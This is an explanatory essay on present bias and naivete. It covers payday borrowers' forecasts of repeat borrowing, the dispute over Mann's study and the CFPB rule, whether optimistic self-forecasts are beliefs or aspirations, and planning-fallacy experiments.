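A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower repays in a single payment, usually on her next payday. The typical fee is $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, an annual interest rate of 391 percent. She leaves the lender a post-dated check, which it can cash if she doesn't come back to pay. According to Allcott and colleagues, Americans borrowed $35 billion this way in 2016 and paid $6 billion in interest and fees.

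Fees add up when people borrow repeatedly. Borrowers in Allcott and colleagues' study took out $373 on average, which costs about $53 under Indiana's price caps. After seven such loans in a row, a borrower has paid about $374 in fees and must still repay the $373. At the lender the researchers worked with, customers borrowed again within eight weeks after 80 percent of their loans in 2017. The new loan was for exactly the same amount 68 percent of the time, so most people were not gradually paying off the debt.

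The 80 percent is a share of loans, not of borrowers, so someone who borrows ten times in a row accounts for nine loans that are followed by another. American Banker's *What's Missing from Payday Lending Debate?* reports that borrowers repay about half of new payday loans within a month but roll over about 20 percent at least six times.

Repeat borrowing looks like procrastination, but some borrowers may have foreseen it. Repaying leaves a borrower short of money now, while renewing the loan costs her later, so a naif may renew every two weeks, each time wrongly expecting to repay on the next payday. A sophisticate may have known that she would keep renewing and borrowed anyway. Another borrower may have known from the start that she would need the money for three months and thought it worth the fees.

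### How lenders can profit from optimism

Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïveté about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, showed how lenders can design loans around this mistake. Suppose a lender offers $400 for a car repair. The borrower can repay $435 on the due date or $480 a month later, and the lender needs the $480 to cover its costs. Her present bias is β = 0.9, but she believes it is β̂ = 0.95. When she signs, she expects to weigh the later payment at 0.95 × $480 = $456 on the due date, which is more than $435, so she plans to pay on time. When the due date comes, she weighs it at 0.9 × $480 = $432, which is less than $435, so she pays late. If the repair is worth $460 to her, she expects to gain $25 from the loan but loses $20.

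A sophisticate would foresee paying $480 and refuse the loan. A borrower with β̂ = 0.91, who foresees 90 percent of her bias, would still accept it because she expects to count the later payment as only $436.80. Competition doesn't protect her, because lenders compete by lowering the price of paying on time, the price she looks at, and recover the money from late payments. Heidhues and Kőszegi concluded that banning large penalties for deferring small amounts could make borrowers better off.

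Payday loans differ from this example in that the main lenders in Indiana charge the maximum legal fee from the first loan, so they don't offer a bargain to people who repay on time. The theory also assumes that borrowers face no uncertainty about how hard repayment will be, which is why such a small error matters so much. People could still take out payday loans because they wrongly expect to repay them soon.

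### What borrowers predicted

Between January and March 2019, recruiters in 41 of the lender's Indiana shops asked customers taking out loans to complete a survey on an iPad. Of the 13,191 people who borrowed on those days, 2,122 finished it. The researchers analyzed the 1,205 who passed attention and comprehension checks and gave consistent answers. Including the others changed the results little.

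On average, these borrowers thought they had a 70 percent chance of taking out another payday loan within eight weeks. In the control group, which was offered no reward for staying out of debt, 74 percent did. This error was much smaller than the one gym members made.

Experts expected borrowers to predict their own borrowing much less accurately than they did. Before releasing the paper, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 103 people who knew about payday lending or behavioral economics, most of them academic economists. They told them that about 70 percent of borrowers would borrow again and asked what borrowers would predict. The average guess was 40 percent, which implies an error of 30 percentage points, while the borrowers' actual error was 4 points.

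Inexperienced borrowers did underestimate their chance of borrowing again, by 20 percentage points. These were the people, about a quarter of the sample, who had taken out no more than three loans from the lender in the previous six months. The rest were right on average. The error was 2.7 points smaller for each additional recent loan, mainly because experienced borrowers made higher forecasts, not because they borrowed less. These comparisons are between different people at one time, so novices and experienced borrowers may differ in other ways. But adjusting for income, credit score, loan size and other characteristics only reduced the 2.7-point difference to 2.2 points.

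The question was whether people would borrow at all within eight weeks, so taking out one more loan counted the same as taking out four. A borrower could therefore answer correctly and still badly underestimate how long she would stay in debt.

### Predicting how long the debt will last

*Assessing the Optimism of Payday Loan Borrowers* (Mann, 2013) asked people taking out a payday loan how long they expected to be in debt, then used the lender's records to see when they first went a full pay period without borrowing. About 60 percent predicted the length of time accurately, and Mann rejected the view that nearly all long-term use comes from lenders' deception and borrowers' self-deception.

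Reports differ on how close a guess had to be to count as accurate. Allcott and colleagues say that the 60 percent were right to within three days. American Banker, apparently describing the same study, says they were right to within two weeks, and that the rest were split evenly between guessing too high and too low. Under the two-week standard, a borrower with two-week loans could be off by an entire loan and still count as accurate.

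The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used Mann's data to argue that many borrowers don't understand their own risk. In 2017 it issued a rule that would have required payday lenders to check whether customers could afford to repay. The Bureau concluded from charts Mann had supplied that borrowers' predictions were not correlated with how long they stayed in debt. Some borrowers spent more than 140 days in debt, the length of ten two-week loans, and some predicted that they would, but nobody did both. When the Bureau proposed to drop the requirement, it reported in the Federal Register (2019) that Mann had called its use of his work "inaccurate and misleading".

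Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose that 80 of 100 borrowers expect to be in debt for one month and 20 expect two months. In each group, 80 percent are actually in debt for one month and 20 percent for two. Then 68 borrowers predict correctly, 16 guess too low and 16 guess too high. The group's average forecast is exactly right, even though a borrower's own forecast doesn't help predict how long she will be in debt.

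The Bureau's point about the longest debts is weaker than it seems. The people who stay in debt longest include those with the worst luck, so they would tend to have guessed too low even if all borrowers knew their true odds. The missing correlation between predictions and outcomes is more troubling, although the Bureau did not have Mann's complete data. Allcott and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who predicted more borrowing were more likely to borrow. The relationship was weaker than perfect forecasts would produce, which they attribute partly to people rounding their answers.

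Mann's sample was also narrow. He surveyed customers of one lender at a limited number of shops in five states, and more than half were in Florida and Louisiana. According to Allcott and colleagues, he included only people who had not borrowed in the previous 30 days, so the results may not apply to people already in a long run of loans.

The payday industry had a role in collecting Mann's data. According to the Freakonomics Radio episode *Are Payday Loans Really as Evil as People Say?*, the survey firm was hired by the president of the Consumer Credit Research Foundation, which payday lenders fund. Mann said the foundation did not pay him or try to influence his findings, but his article does not disclose its involvement. In *Tracking the Payday-Loan Industry's Ties to Academic Research*, Werth (2016) reports that several other researchers thank the foundation for funding or data. Allcott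 and colleagues also depended on a lender's cooperation, but their agreement gave the lender no right to review the paper before publication.

The Bureau revoked the affordability requirement in 2020. It also declined to draw national conclusions from Allcott and colleagues' study, because the study covered only one lender in one state (Federal Register, 2020).

### Inferring beliefs without asking

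Paige Marta Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman (2018) studied records of borrowing and default and reached a different conclusion about naivete. Some people renew a loan many times and then default. A sophisticated borrower who expected to default eventually would do it early to save the fees, so in Skiba and Tobacman's model only naivete can explain these long runs of loans.

Heidhues and Strack's objection to estimates based on timing also applies here. Allcott and colleagues point out that a borrower with no present bias might renew a loan for months while waiting for an unusually good paycheck, and default only if it doesn't come. If income varies in this way, paying the fee to renew gives the borrower another chance to repay.

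Another approach is to give borrowers information and see whether they change their minds. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2011) reports a field experiment at a national chain of payday lenders. Giving borrowers information about the cost of repeat borrowing reduced their use of payday loans by about 11 percent over the next four months.

Allcott and colleagues consider this consistent with their finding that novices are too optimistic, since people who learn how often others borrow again may raise their own forecasts. But a borrower who already expected to renew six times might never have added up the fees, and she would also borrow less after seeing the total, with no change in her β̂.

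Theresa Kuchler and Michaela Pagel (2018), in *Sticking to Your Plan*, studied users of an online financial service who had set their own plans for paying off credit-card debt. Many did not keep to their plans. Kuchler and Pagel separated naive from sophisticated users by looking at how much their spending rose after payday. In their model, a larger rise indicates more present bias, and sophisticated users are the only ones for whom the size of the rise depends on how much money they have available. The researchers did not compare this classification with forecasts, so it depends on the model being right.

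### Foreseeing a lapse without preventing it

The borrowers in Indiana expected to borrow again and would have paid to make it less likely. On average, they thought the offer of $100 for staying out of payday debt would lower their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. They valued the offer at $52, 30 percent more than the $40 it would be worth to someone without present bias.

This $12 behavior change premium probably understates how much borrowers wanted to change, because they disliked risk and valued a 50 percent chance of $100 at only $42. In response to a direct question, 54 percent said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and 10 percent said they would not like it at all. The premium was about $1.09 higher for each loan a person had taken out in the past six months, and experienced borrowers also predicted their borrowing more accurately.

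Allcott and colleagues estimated β and β̂ from these answers. Borrowers expected $100 to reduce their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, or one point for every $5. They underestimated their borrowing by 4 points. If we ignore risk aversion, this is like expecting repayment to matter $20 more to them than it did. The average debt including the fee was about $426, so β/β̂ is roughly $406/$426, or 0.95.

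The full estimates depend on how strongly people dislike risk. The table gives the two extremes that the researchers considered, with awareness shares calculated from their averages:

| Borrowers | Assumed risk aversion | β | β̂ | β/β̂ | Awareness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | As in the coin flip | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 92% |
| | None | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 76% |
| 0–3 recent loans | As in the coin flip | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 73% |
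| | None | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 30% |
| 4 or more recent loans | As in the coin flip | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 100% |
| | None | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |

The awareness share for all borrowers is at least twice the 36 percent estimated for gym members. For novices, the share could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, even before allowing for sampling error.

These borrowers were much worse at predicting how the reward would affect them. They expected it to reduce their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, but it reduced borrowing by only 3.8 points, to about 70 percent. Experienced borrowers were no better than novices at this prediction. People who expected the reward to have no effect were right, while those who expected it to help overestimated its effect by a lot.

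Naivete about present bias explains little of this error. In the model, a β̂ about 5 percent too high would make people overestimate the weight of a $100 reward by about 5 percent, but participants actually expected five times the true effect. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have underestimated how much their finances vary, or failed to foresee that they would forget the offer. Even after reminders, only 44 percent of people who earned the $100 gift card claimed it, compared with 76 percent for the $10 card that everyone received soon after the survey.

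The researchers estimate β̂ from the predicted effect of the reward rather than its actual effect, because they want to know what people believed. That is reasonable if borrowers reported their true beliefs. But if they actually expected a drop of only 10 points, each point would represent $10 instead of $5, and the ratio β/β̂ without risk aversion would fall from 0.95 to about 0.91.

Accurate forecasts don't mean that borrowers can stop themselves. Allcott and colleagues simulated people who choose how much to borrow and then decide every two weeks whether to repay, renew or default, with unpredictable changes in how hard repayment is. The table shows one set of results:

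| Simulated borrower | β | β̂ | Average loan | Chance of borrowing again | Average total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1 | 1 | $403 | 42% | $488 |
| Sophisticated | 0.74 | 0.74 | $391 | 76% | $592 |
| As estimated | 0.74 | 0.77 | $394 | 78% | $610 |
| Naive | 0.74 | 1 | $403 | 85% | $724 |

Making the naive borrower fully sophisticated lowers her chance of borrowing again by 9 points, and removing her present bias as well lowers it by another 34 points. A sophisticated borrower can take out a slightly smaller loan and repay a little sooner because she knows that if she puts off repaying once, she may do it again. But when the loan comes due, repaying still leaves her less to spend that week, and she has no way to force herself to do it. Indiana's limit on repeat borrowing doesn't help much, because after five loans in a row borrowers have to wait only seven days,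 which is shorter than a pay cycle.

More time to repay may not help either. Allcott and colleagues report that, in a study by Susan Payne Carter and colleagues (2019), borrowers who had longer to repay were no more likely to do so. Many borrowers still wanted the option of renewing. In the Indiana survey, more borrowers said that a restriction on repeat borrowing would be bad for them than said it would be good, perhaps because they expected emergencies.

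### Would borrowers be better off without the loans?

Studies of access to payday loans have found mixed effects. Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites research linking access to more difficulty paying bills and more closed bank accounts, but also to fewer bounced checks and fewer foreclosures after natural disasters. Such studies don't show how to weigh the harms against the benefits, so Allcott and colleagues used their simulations to compare policies by the long-run criterion.

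With a $500 limit on each loan, the simulated borrowers got 89 to 96 percent of the benefit that people without present bias would get. A ban that pushed them to lenders charging $25 per $100 reduced this to between 75 and 90 percent, and a ban on all such borrowing would remove the benefit. Lowering the loan limit to $400 also hurt them. Requiring repayment after a few renewals raised the benefit to between 93 and 97 percent, because it made borrowers repay sooner, as they had wanted to in advance.

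The results depend on the model. Allcott and colleagues caution that their estimates come from 1,205 people and could change with a different survey design. They observed only six months of previous borrowing and did not vary experience at random, so they can't be sure that novices become more accurate by learning. Their simulations assume that people always renew for the same amount and have no other misconceptions, such as not knowing about cheaper credit. The simulations also don't estimate what would happen if states removed their existing limits and disclosure rules.

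Not everyone accepts the long-run criterion, but the researchers think a different standard would probably make most regulation look worse. Their support for limits on repeat borrowing is also less secure because the model leaves out the possibility that such a limit would turn one long run of loans into several shorter ones, which would undo some of the benefit.

The simulations also assume that the borrower needs a loan. In the main version, she has a car repair that she can pay for only by borrowing, and the simulations measure how well the loan serves her from then on. Present bias may be one reason she had no savings for the repair, and the model leaves out that harm.

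## Are optimistic self-forecasts beliefs or aspirations?

When a gym member says she will go 15 times next month and then goes 9 times, researchers usually treat 15 as the number she expected. But she may have been stating a goal, encouraging herself or trying to make a good impression, while privately expecting to go 9 times.

Reporting aspirations instead of beliefs would greatly affect estimates of naivete, because a naif expects to do exactly what she now wishes to do. The gym member with β = 0.6 wants to go on 15 evenings out of 30 and goes on 9. She will forecast 15 if she is naive and believes it, but also if she is sophisticated and answers with her wish. A researcher who compared forecasts with attendance would put her awareness share at 0 in both cases, although in the second it is 1. Even a partly aspirational answer, such as saying 12 when she expects 9, would make her look more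 naive than she is.

### Predictions built on intentions

Koehler and Poon (2006) proposed that people predict their own behavior by starting from how strongly they intend to do it now, then adjusting too little for everything else that affects whether they will. In one of their studies, students estimated about two weeks ahead how likely they were to give blood at a campus clinic, and only 20 percent gave blood. The predictions closely followed the strength of the students' intentions, but donations rose much less with intentions than the predictions implied.

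In another of their experiments, people estimated their chance of completing an online survey to help a student's research. Telling some of them that their help was crucial, rather than merely useful, raised their intentions and predictions but had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey began hardly changed predictions but substantially increased participation.

Psychologists in Ontario, Canada, later tested the idea on everyday projects. They stopped shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project and asked how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. The 130 shoppers they reached again had put their chances at 92 percent on average, but 75 percent had finished. Thirteen of the 87 who had been completely certain had not finished. In a telephone survey, 266 people named a project or leisure activity they hoped to complete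 within three months but had not begun. They put their chances at 67 percent on average, but 31 percent succeeded. People aged 40 and over were no more realistic than younger ones.

The Ontario researchers found little evidence that people make optimistic predictions because they don't think about what could go wrong. Participants who rated likely obstacles and competing demands before making their predictions gave predictions no lower than other people's. In the telephone survey, participants rated obstacles as no more important afterwards than they had expected. In a third study, reading a list of things that might stop them from giving blood made students more willing to admit that such things could affect them, but didn't change their predictions. People seem to allow for the obstacles they can name, but still rely too heavily on their intentions when much of what will happen is unpredictable.

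The researchers asked participants both "How likely are you to do it?" and "How much do you want to do it?" The answers were closely related but not interchangeable, which suggests that participants did not simply hear the first question as the second. People's predictions also matched their behavior better than their intentions did. Among the shoppers, predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with finishing the project, compared with 0.22 for intentions. Once the researchers knew a person's prediction, her stated intention did not help them forecast the outcome.

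A forecast based on intentions can be a sincere but badly formed belief. A naif forms her forecast this way when she assumes that on Thursday she will still want what she wants on Monday. But these studies can't show how much of the optimism came from present bias, because people also fail to follow through for other reasons, such as forgetting, falling ill or running out of supplies.

### Predictions as encouragement

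Ying Zhang and Ayelet Fishbach (2010) found in five studies that people made more optimistic predictions when they expected obstacles, and that these predictions motivated them to try harder. When the researchers asked for accuracy, people who expected obstacles made less optimistic predictions, as they would if a forecast were only an estimate. This suggests that the same person can give an encouraging number or a realistic one, depending on what she thinks the question is for.

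People may not always have a realistic forecast to give. The Ontario researchers asked people how likely they were to "actually" complete their projects and explained that 100 percent meant certainty, but the answers people gave by telephone were still 36 percentage points too high.

Making a prediction can also change behavior. In three experiments, Steven Sherman (1980) asked people to predict their own conduct, such as whether they would volunteer for charity. Their predictions were wrong about how people behave when nobody asks them for a prediction, but those who had made predictions then tended to act as they had predicted. Williams, Block and Fitzsimons (2006) found that asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who later reported exercising from 14 to 26 percent.

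Aspirational answers make people look more naive than they are, because they widen the gap between forecast and behavior. But if giving a forecast spurs people to do more, it narrows the gap and makes them look less naive. For example, a gym member who would have gone 7 times might go 8 times because she told a researcher she would go 12 times.

### Why confidence may be worth protecting

A person can also have a reason to be sincerely optimistic. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole give three benefits of confidence: it is pleasant, it helps people convince others of their abilities, and it sustains effort. They focus on effort, where confidence helps because people are present-biased.

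Suppose a project takes effort worth 30 now and brings a benefit of 100 later if it succeeds. In advance, the person wants to do it if the chance of success is above 30 percent. When the time comes, with β = 0.7 and no other discounting, she values the benefit at only 70 and does the project only if the chance is above 43 percent. She will start if she still thinks her chance is 50 percent, but not if she has learned that it is 40 percent, even though she wanted to in advance. Her earlier self therefore has a reason to keep the bad news from her later self. The danger of such overconfidence is that, if her true chance is 25 percent, believing it is 50 percent leads her to put in effort worth 30 for an average benefit of 25.

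People can protect their confidence by avoiding information that might lower it. In an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner (2018), a third of participants declined free information about whether their pay per task was high or low. Participants who didn't know their rate worked about as hard as those who knew it was high. People may also spoil their own performance, for example by drinking before a test, so that they can't judge their ability from a failure. Or they can influence what they remember by dwelling on praise and avoiding reminders of failure.

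The effect of selective memory is limited in this model because people know they tend to forget bad news. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 receive bad news, which means their chance of success is 40 percent, while the other 40 receive none and have a 65 percent chance. If all 60 forget the news and everyone allows for such forgetting, all 100 will put their chance at 50 percent, the group average. The 60 are now too optimistic and do a project they would otherwise have avoided. The other 40 are too pessimistic because they can't be sure they never received bad news.

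The model can therefore explain why most people overrate themselves, but not why a group's average forecast is too high, as it was among gym members. Within the model, the average would be too high only if people trusted their flattering memories too much.

The optimism in this model also concerns ability, not self-control. The person protects her confidence because she expects to be tempted to give up. She may therefore be sophisticated about her present bias and still make a hopeful forecast. If her confidence gets her to work, the forecast may come true.

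### Students before an exam

If people inflate their beliefs to motivate themselves, they should do it most when effort matters most and stop when it no longer does. Bönisch, König and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs as a Means of Self-Control?*, looked for this pattern in a first-year microeconomics course at Humboldt University in Berlin. They repeatedly asked students what percentage of the exam points they would score if they studied for 20 hours in the final two weeks, and if they studied for 40. The difference between the two answers is how much the student believes 20 extra hours of study would raise their score.

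In their model, a subconscious "planner" inflates this belief to offset present bias. Suppose the extra hours would really add 16 points and the student has β = 0.8. If she believes they would add 20, she will weigh the benefit at 0.8 × 20 = 16 and study as much as someone without present bias. But deceiving oneself takes mental effort, so the planner inflates the belief by less than this. After the exam, an inflated belief has no use and should disappear.

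Students might also revise their beliefs because of something they learned in lectures. To allow for this, Bönisch and colleagues compared 60 students who took the exam in February with 24 who took it in April. Both groups attended the same lectures but needed motivation at different times. Students about to take the exam expected 3.0 more points from the extra hours than students whose exam was further away or already over, a difference of about 20 percent. After the exam, their estimates fell by 2.9 points relative to the other group's.

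These results are statistically significant only when the researchers combine the two exam dates. Of the 214 students who began the survey, 84 were left in the analysis, and the researchers calculate that a reliable test of the rise would need between 1.2 and 12 times as many. The students also chose their own exam dates. After the exam, students who had studied too little may have consoled themselves that more work wouldn't have helped, which could explain the fall but not the rise beforehand.

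An experiment by Lobeck (2022) provides similar evidence. Participants did a tedious task and received an unclear hint about whether their pay depended on effort or chance. Those who knew they would have to do the task again were more inclined to believe that their pay depended on effort. But the experiment had only one laboratory session, so it is uncertain how much present bias contributed to this result.

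The Berlin students were also optimistic about how much they would study. Shortly before the exam, the February group predicted 43.25 hours of study in the final two weeks, and afterwards they reported 38.69. Across both groups, students who overestimated their hours by more also tended to inflate their beliefs about the returns to studying by more, with a correlation of 0.34. Students who believed in higher returns also studied more, or expected to, so the stated beliefs were at least partly sincere. A student may be unaware of her present bias, as her forecast of her hours suggests, while her inflated belief about the value of studying partly offsets it.

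### Goals, forecasts and money

Carrera and colleagues asked gym members for both a goal and a forecast, which allows a more direct comparison. *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control* (Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, 2023) reports that their average goal was 12 percentage points a day higher than their average forecast, or about 3.4 more visits over four weeks. Without a reward, members forecast 11.5 visits, so their goal was about 15, but they went about 7 times. Members evidently understood that a forecast is different from a goal, but their forecast was only about 3 visits below their goal, when an accurate one would have been nearly 8 below.

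Some of the remaining error could be aspiration, since a person can report a number that is below her goal but above what she expects. But members had little hope of impressing the researchers with a false number, because they had given them their membership barcodes and permission to look up their past and future visits.

Members who overestimated their past attendance made more optimistic forecasts and were willing to pay less for encouragement. When Sial and colleagues divided members by how much they overestimated their past visits, those above the midpoint would pay $0.98 to add one visit to their future attendance, compared with $2.51 for those below it. This makes sense if the optimists really thought they needed less help.

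This evidence is weaker than it looks because these amounts come from the behavior change premium, which depends on the forecast. If a member forecasts 12 visits but expects only 10, her premium is $2 too low for each dollar added to the reward. Overstating her forecast would therefore also make her seem less interested in encouragement.

The valuations are more informative. The average premium was $1.20 for each added dollar, but forecasts were more than 4 visits too high. If members had secretly known how often they would go, they must have been willing to pay about $5.50 for the encouragement from each added dollar. That is a lot, but someone with a strong present bias who fully foresaw it might pay it. The valuations therefore rule out boasting by people who see no need for help, but not the possibility that sophisticated members stated their goals as forecasts and were willing to pay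 heavily to reach them.

People's contract choices also suggest that their forecasts are real beliefs. At the Montreal health club, almost all members had chosen the right contract for the number of visits they predicted. At the American gym, the more members overestimated their past attendance, the more likely they were to take a commitment contract to go more often. Someone who privately expected to fall well short would have little reason to take one, unless she thought it would greatly change her behavior. But the link between overestimation and taking a contract is only suggestive, because careless people may both misremember their visits and sign contracts by mistake.

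Most payday borrowers wanted help to avoid payday debt, yet on average they predicted their borrowing fairly accurately, so they weren't reporting a goal. Their hopes may instead have affected their answers about how much a reward would help them, which were too optimistic.

### Telling the two apart

Researchers could ask some participants for a forecast in the usual way and urge others, chosen at random, to be as accurate as possible. If the second group gave lower forecasts, the difference would show how much of the usual answer was aspiration. Offering a few cents for accuracy might help, but a large prize would give people a reason to change their behavior to match their forecast. In Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, the size of the prize did not affect predictions, which counts against deliberate exaggeration in that experiment. But even the smallest prize may have been enough to make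 people answer seriously, so we can infer little from the result about surveys that offer no prize.

Asking people for probabilities makes it harder for them to answer with a goal. A member who says "12 visits" might give herself only a 20 percent chance of reaching 12, in which case she never expected to reach it. But the people in Ontario gave probabilities and were still far too optimistic, so asking for probabilities isn't enough to make forecasts accurate.

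A researcher could also ask the member to predict the attendance of a stranger with the same schedule and record of past visits. The member has no reason to encourage a stranger. If she predicts 8 visits for the stranger and 12 for herself, the extra 4 may be aspiration, or they may reflect a sincere belief that she is an exception. Such a belief is one way to read Fedyk's finding that participants foresaw other people's present bias but not their own.

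Choices with money at stake can show whether an optimistic forecast is a belief or an aspiration, if a person who foresaw her lapse would choose differently. Rewards for going to the gym are a poor test, because an optimist and a sophisticate who wants encouragement will both value them. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is a better one. Suppose the trial is worth $15 to a customer and the subscription then costs $20 a month until she cancels. She says she will cancel before the first payment. If she privately expects to put it off for three months, she expects to pay $60 for something she doesn't want, so she should turn the trial down. Accepting it can't be a way to encourage herself to cancel, because if she declines there will be nothing to cancel. If she understands the terms and still accepts, she probably believes her forecast.

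## When a task runs late, is the cause present bias or a wrong estimate of the work?

Someone may sincerely expect to finish a report by Tuesday and still finish late, for one of two reasons. She may overestimate her future willingness to work, which is naivete about present bias. Or she may misjudge her circumstances, by underestimating how many hours the report will take or overestimating how much free time she will have. An observer who sees only her forecast and the finishing date can't tell which mistake she made.

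### A job that finishes four days late

Suppose a translator thinks a job will take ten hours. She plans to start on Monday and work five hours a day, so she expects to finish on Tuesday. But she starts on Thursday and the job takes fifteen hours, so she finishes on Saturday, four days late.

The five extra hours caused one day of the delay. Present bias doesn't explain that day, because the job would have taken fifteen hours even if she had started on Monday. The other three days came from the late start. If she was free from Monday to Wednesday but didn't feel like working, she misjudged her willingness. If an urgent job for another client filled those days, she misjudged her free time.

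To tell the two causes apart, she could write down in advance when she plans to start, how many hours she expects the job to take, and how much free time she expects each day. She could then log the hours she works and the hours her other commitments take up. One job isn't enough to judge by, since she may have been ill or the text may have been unusually hard. But if she logs twenty jobs and they usually take 50% longer than she predicted, she is underestimating the work. If she often plans to start on a free afternoon and then doesn't, she is probably overestimating her willingness to work.

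A wrong estimate of the work can also cause a late start. If the translation is due on Friday and she thinks it will take two days, she may see no harm in waiting until Thursday. If she had known it would take three, she might have started on Wednesday. So on Monday she should also note how long she thinks the job will take and why she is waiting.

*Motivated Procrastination* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2024) showed experimentally that low estimates make people put work off. Participants had to transcribe sequences of numbers and got only a hint about how many there would be. Two weeks later, the researchers reminded some of them of the hint. Among people whose hint had suggested a heavy workload, those who got no reminder thought a light workload was 10 percentage points more likely than those who got one did, apparently because they had forgotten the unwelcome news.

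The researchers then unexpectedly let everyone do some of the work that day instead of leaving it all for the final session two weeks later. A 10-point increase in the perceived chance of a light workload led people to complete 7 percent fewer sequences that day. Adjusting for people's patience made little difference. Nobody broke a plan, because nobody had expected to work that day, but the experiment shows that a wrong estimate is enough to make people postpone work.

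### The planning fallacy

People who know that similar tasks ran late still expect their own to go quickly. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, traced this error, the planning fallacy, to the kind of information people use. They distinguished an "internal" approach, thinking through the particular task, from an "external" one, asking how long such tasks usually take. Psychologists now often call these the inside and outside views.

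The inside view tends to produce low estimates because a plan can go wrong in many ways. A builder finishes on time only if deliveries arrive, workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each problem may be unlikely, but with ten independent problems that each have a 5 percent chance of occurring, there is a 40 percent chance of at least one. With the outside view, the builder doesn't have to guess what will go wrong, because the time that similar projects took already includes their delays.

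Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honors theses when they would submit them. On average, they predicted they would need another 33.9 days but took 55.5. (These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.) Only 30 percent finished by their predicted date. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that "everything went as poorly as it possibly could".

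The students still knew something about their own progress, since those who predicted a later date generally finished later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

In a second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They were about 70 to 74 percent sure of their predictions but met only about 40 percent of them. Telling some students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so the students probably weren't just trying to make a good impression.

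Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71 percent of their thoughts were about how they would carry out the task, and 3 percent were about problems that might arise. Only 7 percent were about past experience, mostly projects that had gone well. When the researchers asked about a past project that had run late, students tended to blame something temporary or specific to that project. They did this less when explaining a friend's lateness.

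### Recalling past projects

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested whether people would predict better if they thought about their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, due in either one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

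| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recall alone hardly helped. Students remembered that they usually finished about one day before a deadline, yet still expected to finish this assignment much earlier. When they connected their past experience to the current assignment, their average prediction was no longer optimistic, but individual errors were about as large as before. Students were now as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early.

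The actual finishing times did not differ significantly between the three groups. The exercise made students' forecasts more realistic, but it didn't get them to work sooner.

Buehler and colleagues measured when students finished, not how many hours they worked, so these results don't show that people underestimate how long work takes, though they are often cited as evidence of it. The computer assignment took only about an hour. Even if a student expected it to take half that time, the extra half hour would not explain why she finished more than a day late. She must have started later than she expected, because she was busy or put it off. The thesis results have the same ambiguity, since nobody recorded when the students worked.

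In *The Planning Fallacy*, Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008) divide the fallacy into underestimating how long a task will take and spreading effort badly, with most of it left to the end.

### Telling people about their own past choices

In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) designed an experiment to distinguish present bias from optimism about future free time. On a Monday morning, students divided ten short computer tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening. On Monday evening they could change the division, and a random draw decided which choice counted. The students did the same the following week.

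Suppose two students each plan to do five tasks on Monday evening and five on Wednesday evening, and each expects 2 units of other work on both evenings. For both students, the unpleasantness of a further task is proportional to the total work they already have to do that evening.

The first student has β = 0.75 and estimates her other work correctly. On Monday evening, she moves one task to Wednesday, which gives her a load of 4 + 2 = 6 on Monday and 6 + 2 = 8 on Wednesday. She weighs Wednesday's load at 0.75 × 8 = 6, so the two evenings seem equally bad. The second student has no present bias, but her other work on Monday turns out to be 4 units instead of 2. She also moves one task, which gives her a load of 8 on both evenings.

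Both students planned five tasks and did four, but they should react differently if someone reminds them of this a week later. The first student may realize that she is more present-biased than she thought, but she will still want to do five tasks when she chooses in the morning and four when she chooses in the evening. She now has more reason to pay to be held to her morning choice. The second student learns that Mondays are busier than she thought, so she plans four tasks and does four.

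If present bias is the only cause, the information should increase demand for commitment but not reduce how much work people put off. If the cause is optimism about free time, people should put off less work once they have the information, but the effect on demand for commitment is unclear.

At the start of the second week, Breig and colleagues told a random half of the students whether they had moved any tasks the week before. The message was neutral and didn't mention commitment. Students could then say how many extra tasks they would do to have an 80 percent chance, rather than a 20 percent chance, that their morning choice would count.

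Both effects appeared. Among students who received no information, each task put off in the first week was associated with about 0.33 more tasks put off in the second. This link disappeared among students who received the information, which contradicts the idea that present bias was the only cause. The information also raised the value people placed on commitment by 0.44 tasks for each task they had put off, as present bias predicts.

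The increase in demand for commitment is weaker evidence for present bias than the drop in postponement is for optimism, because optimistic students might also have wanted more commitment after seeing their record. The information didn't make students any more likely to keep exactly to their morning choice, which is evidence against the possibility that they stuck to their plans just to appear consistent.

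Breig and colleagues also classified the students who had changed their choices in the first week and then received the information. They attributed the behavior of 39 percent to wrong beliefs, 25 percent to present bias and 21 percent to both, while 15 percent fitted neither explanation. These shares are unreliable because the group was small. Of the 209 students, about 15 percent had put work off in the first week and another 15 percent had moved it forward, so the classification probably covers only about 33 people.

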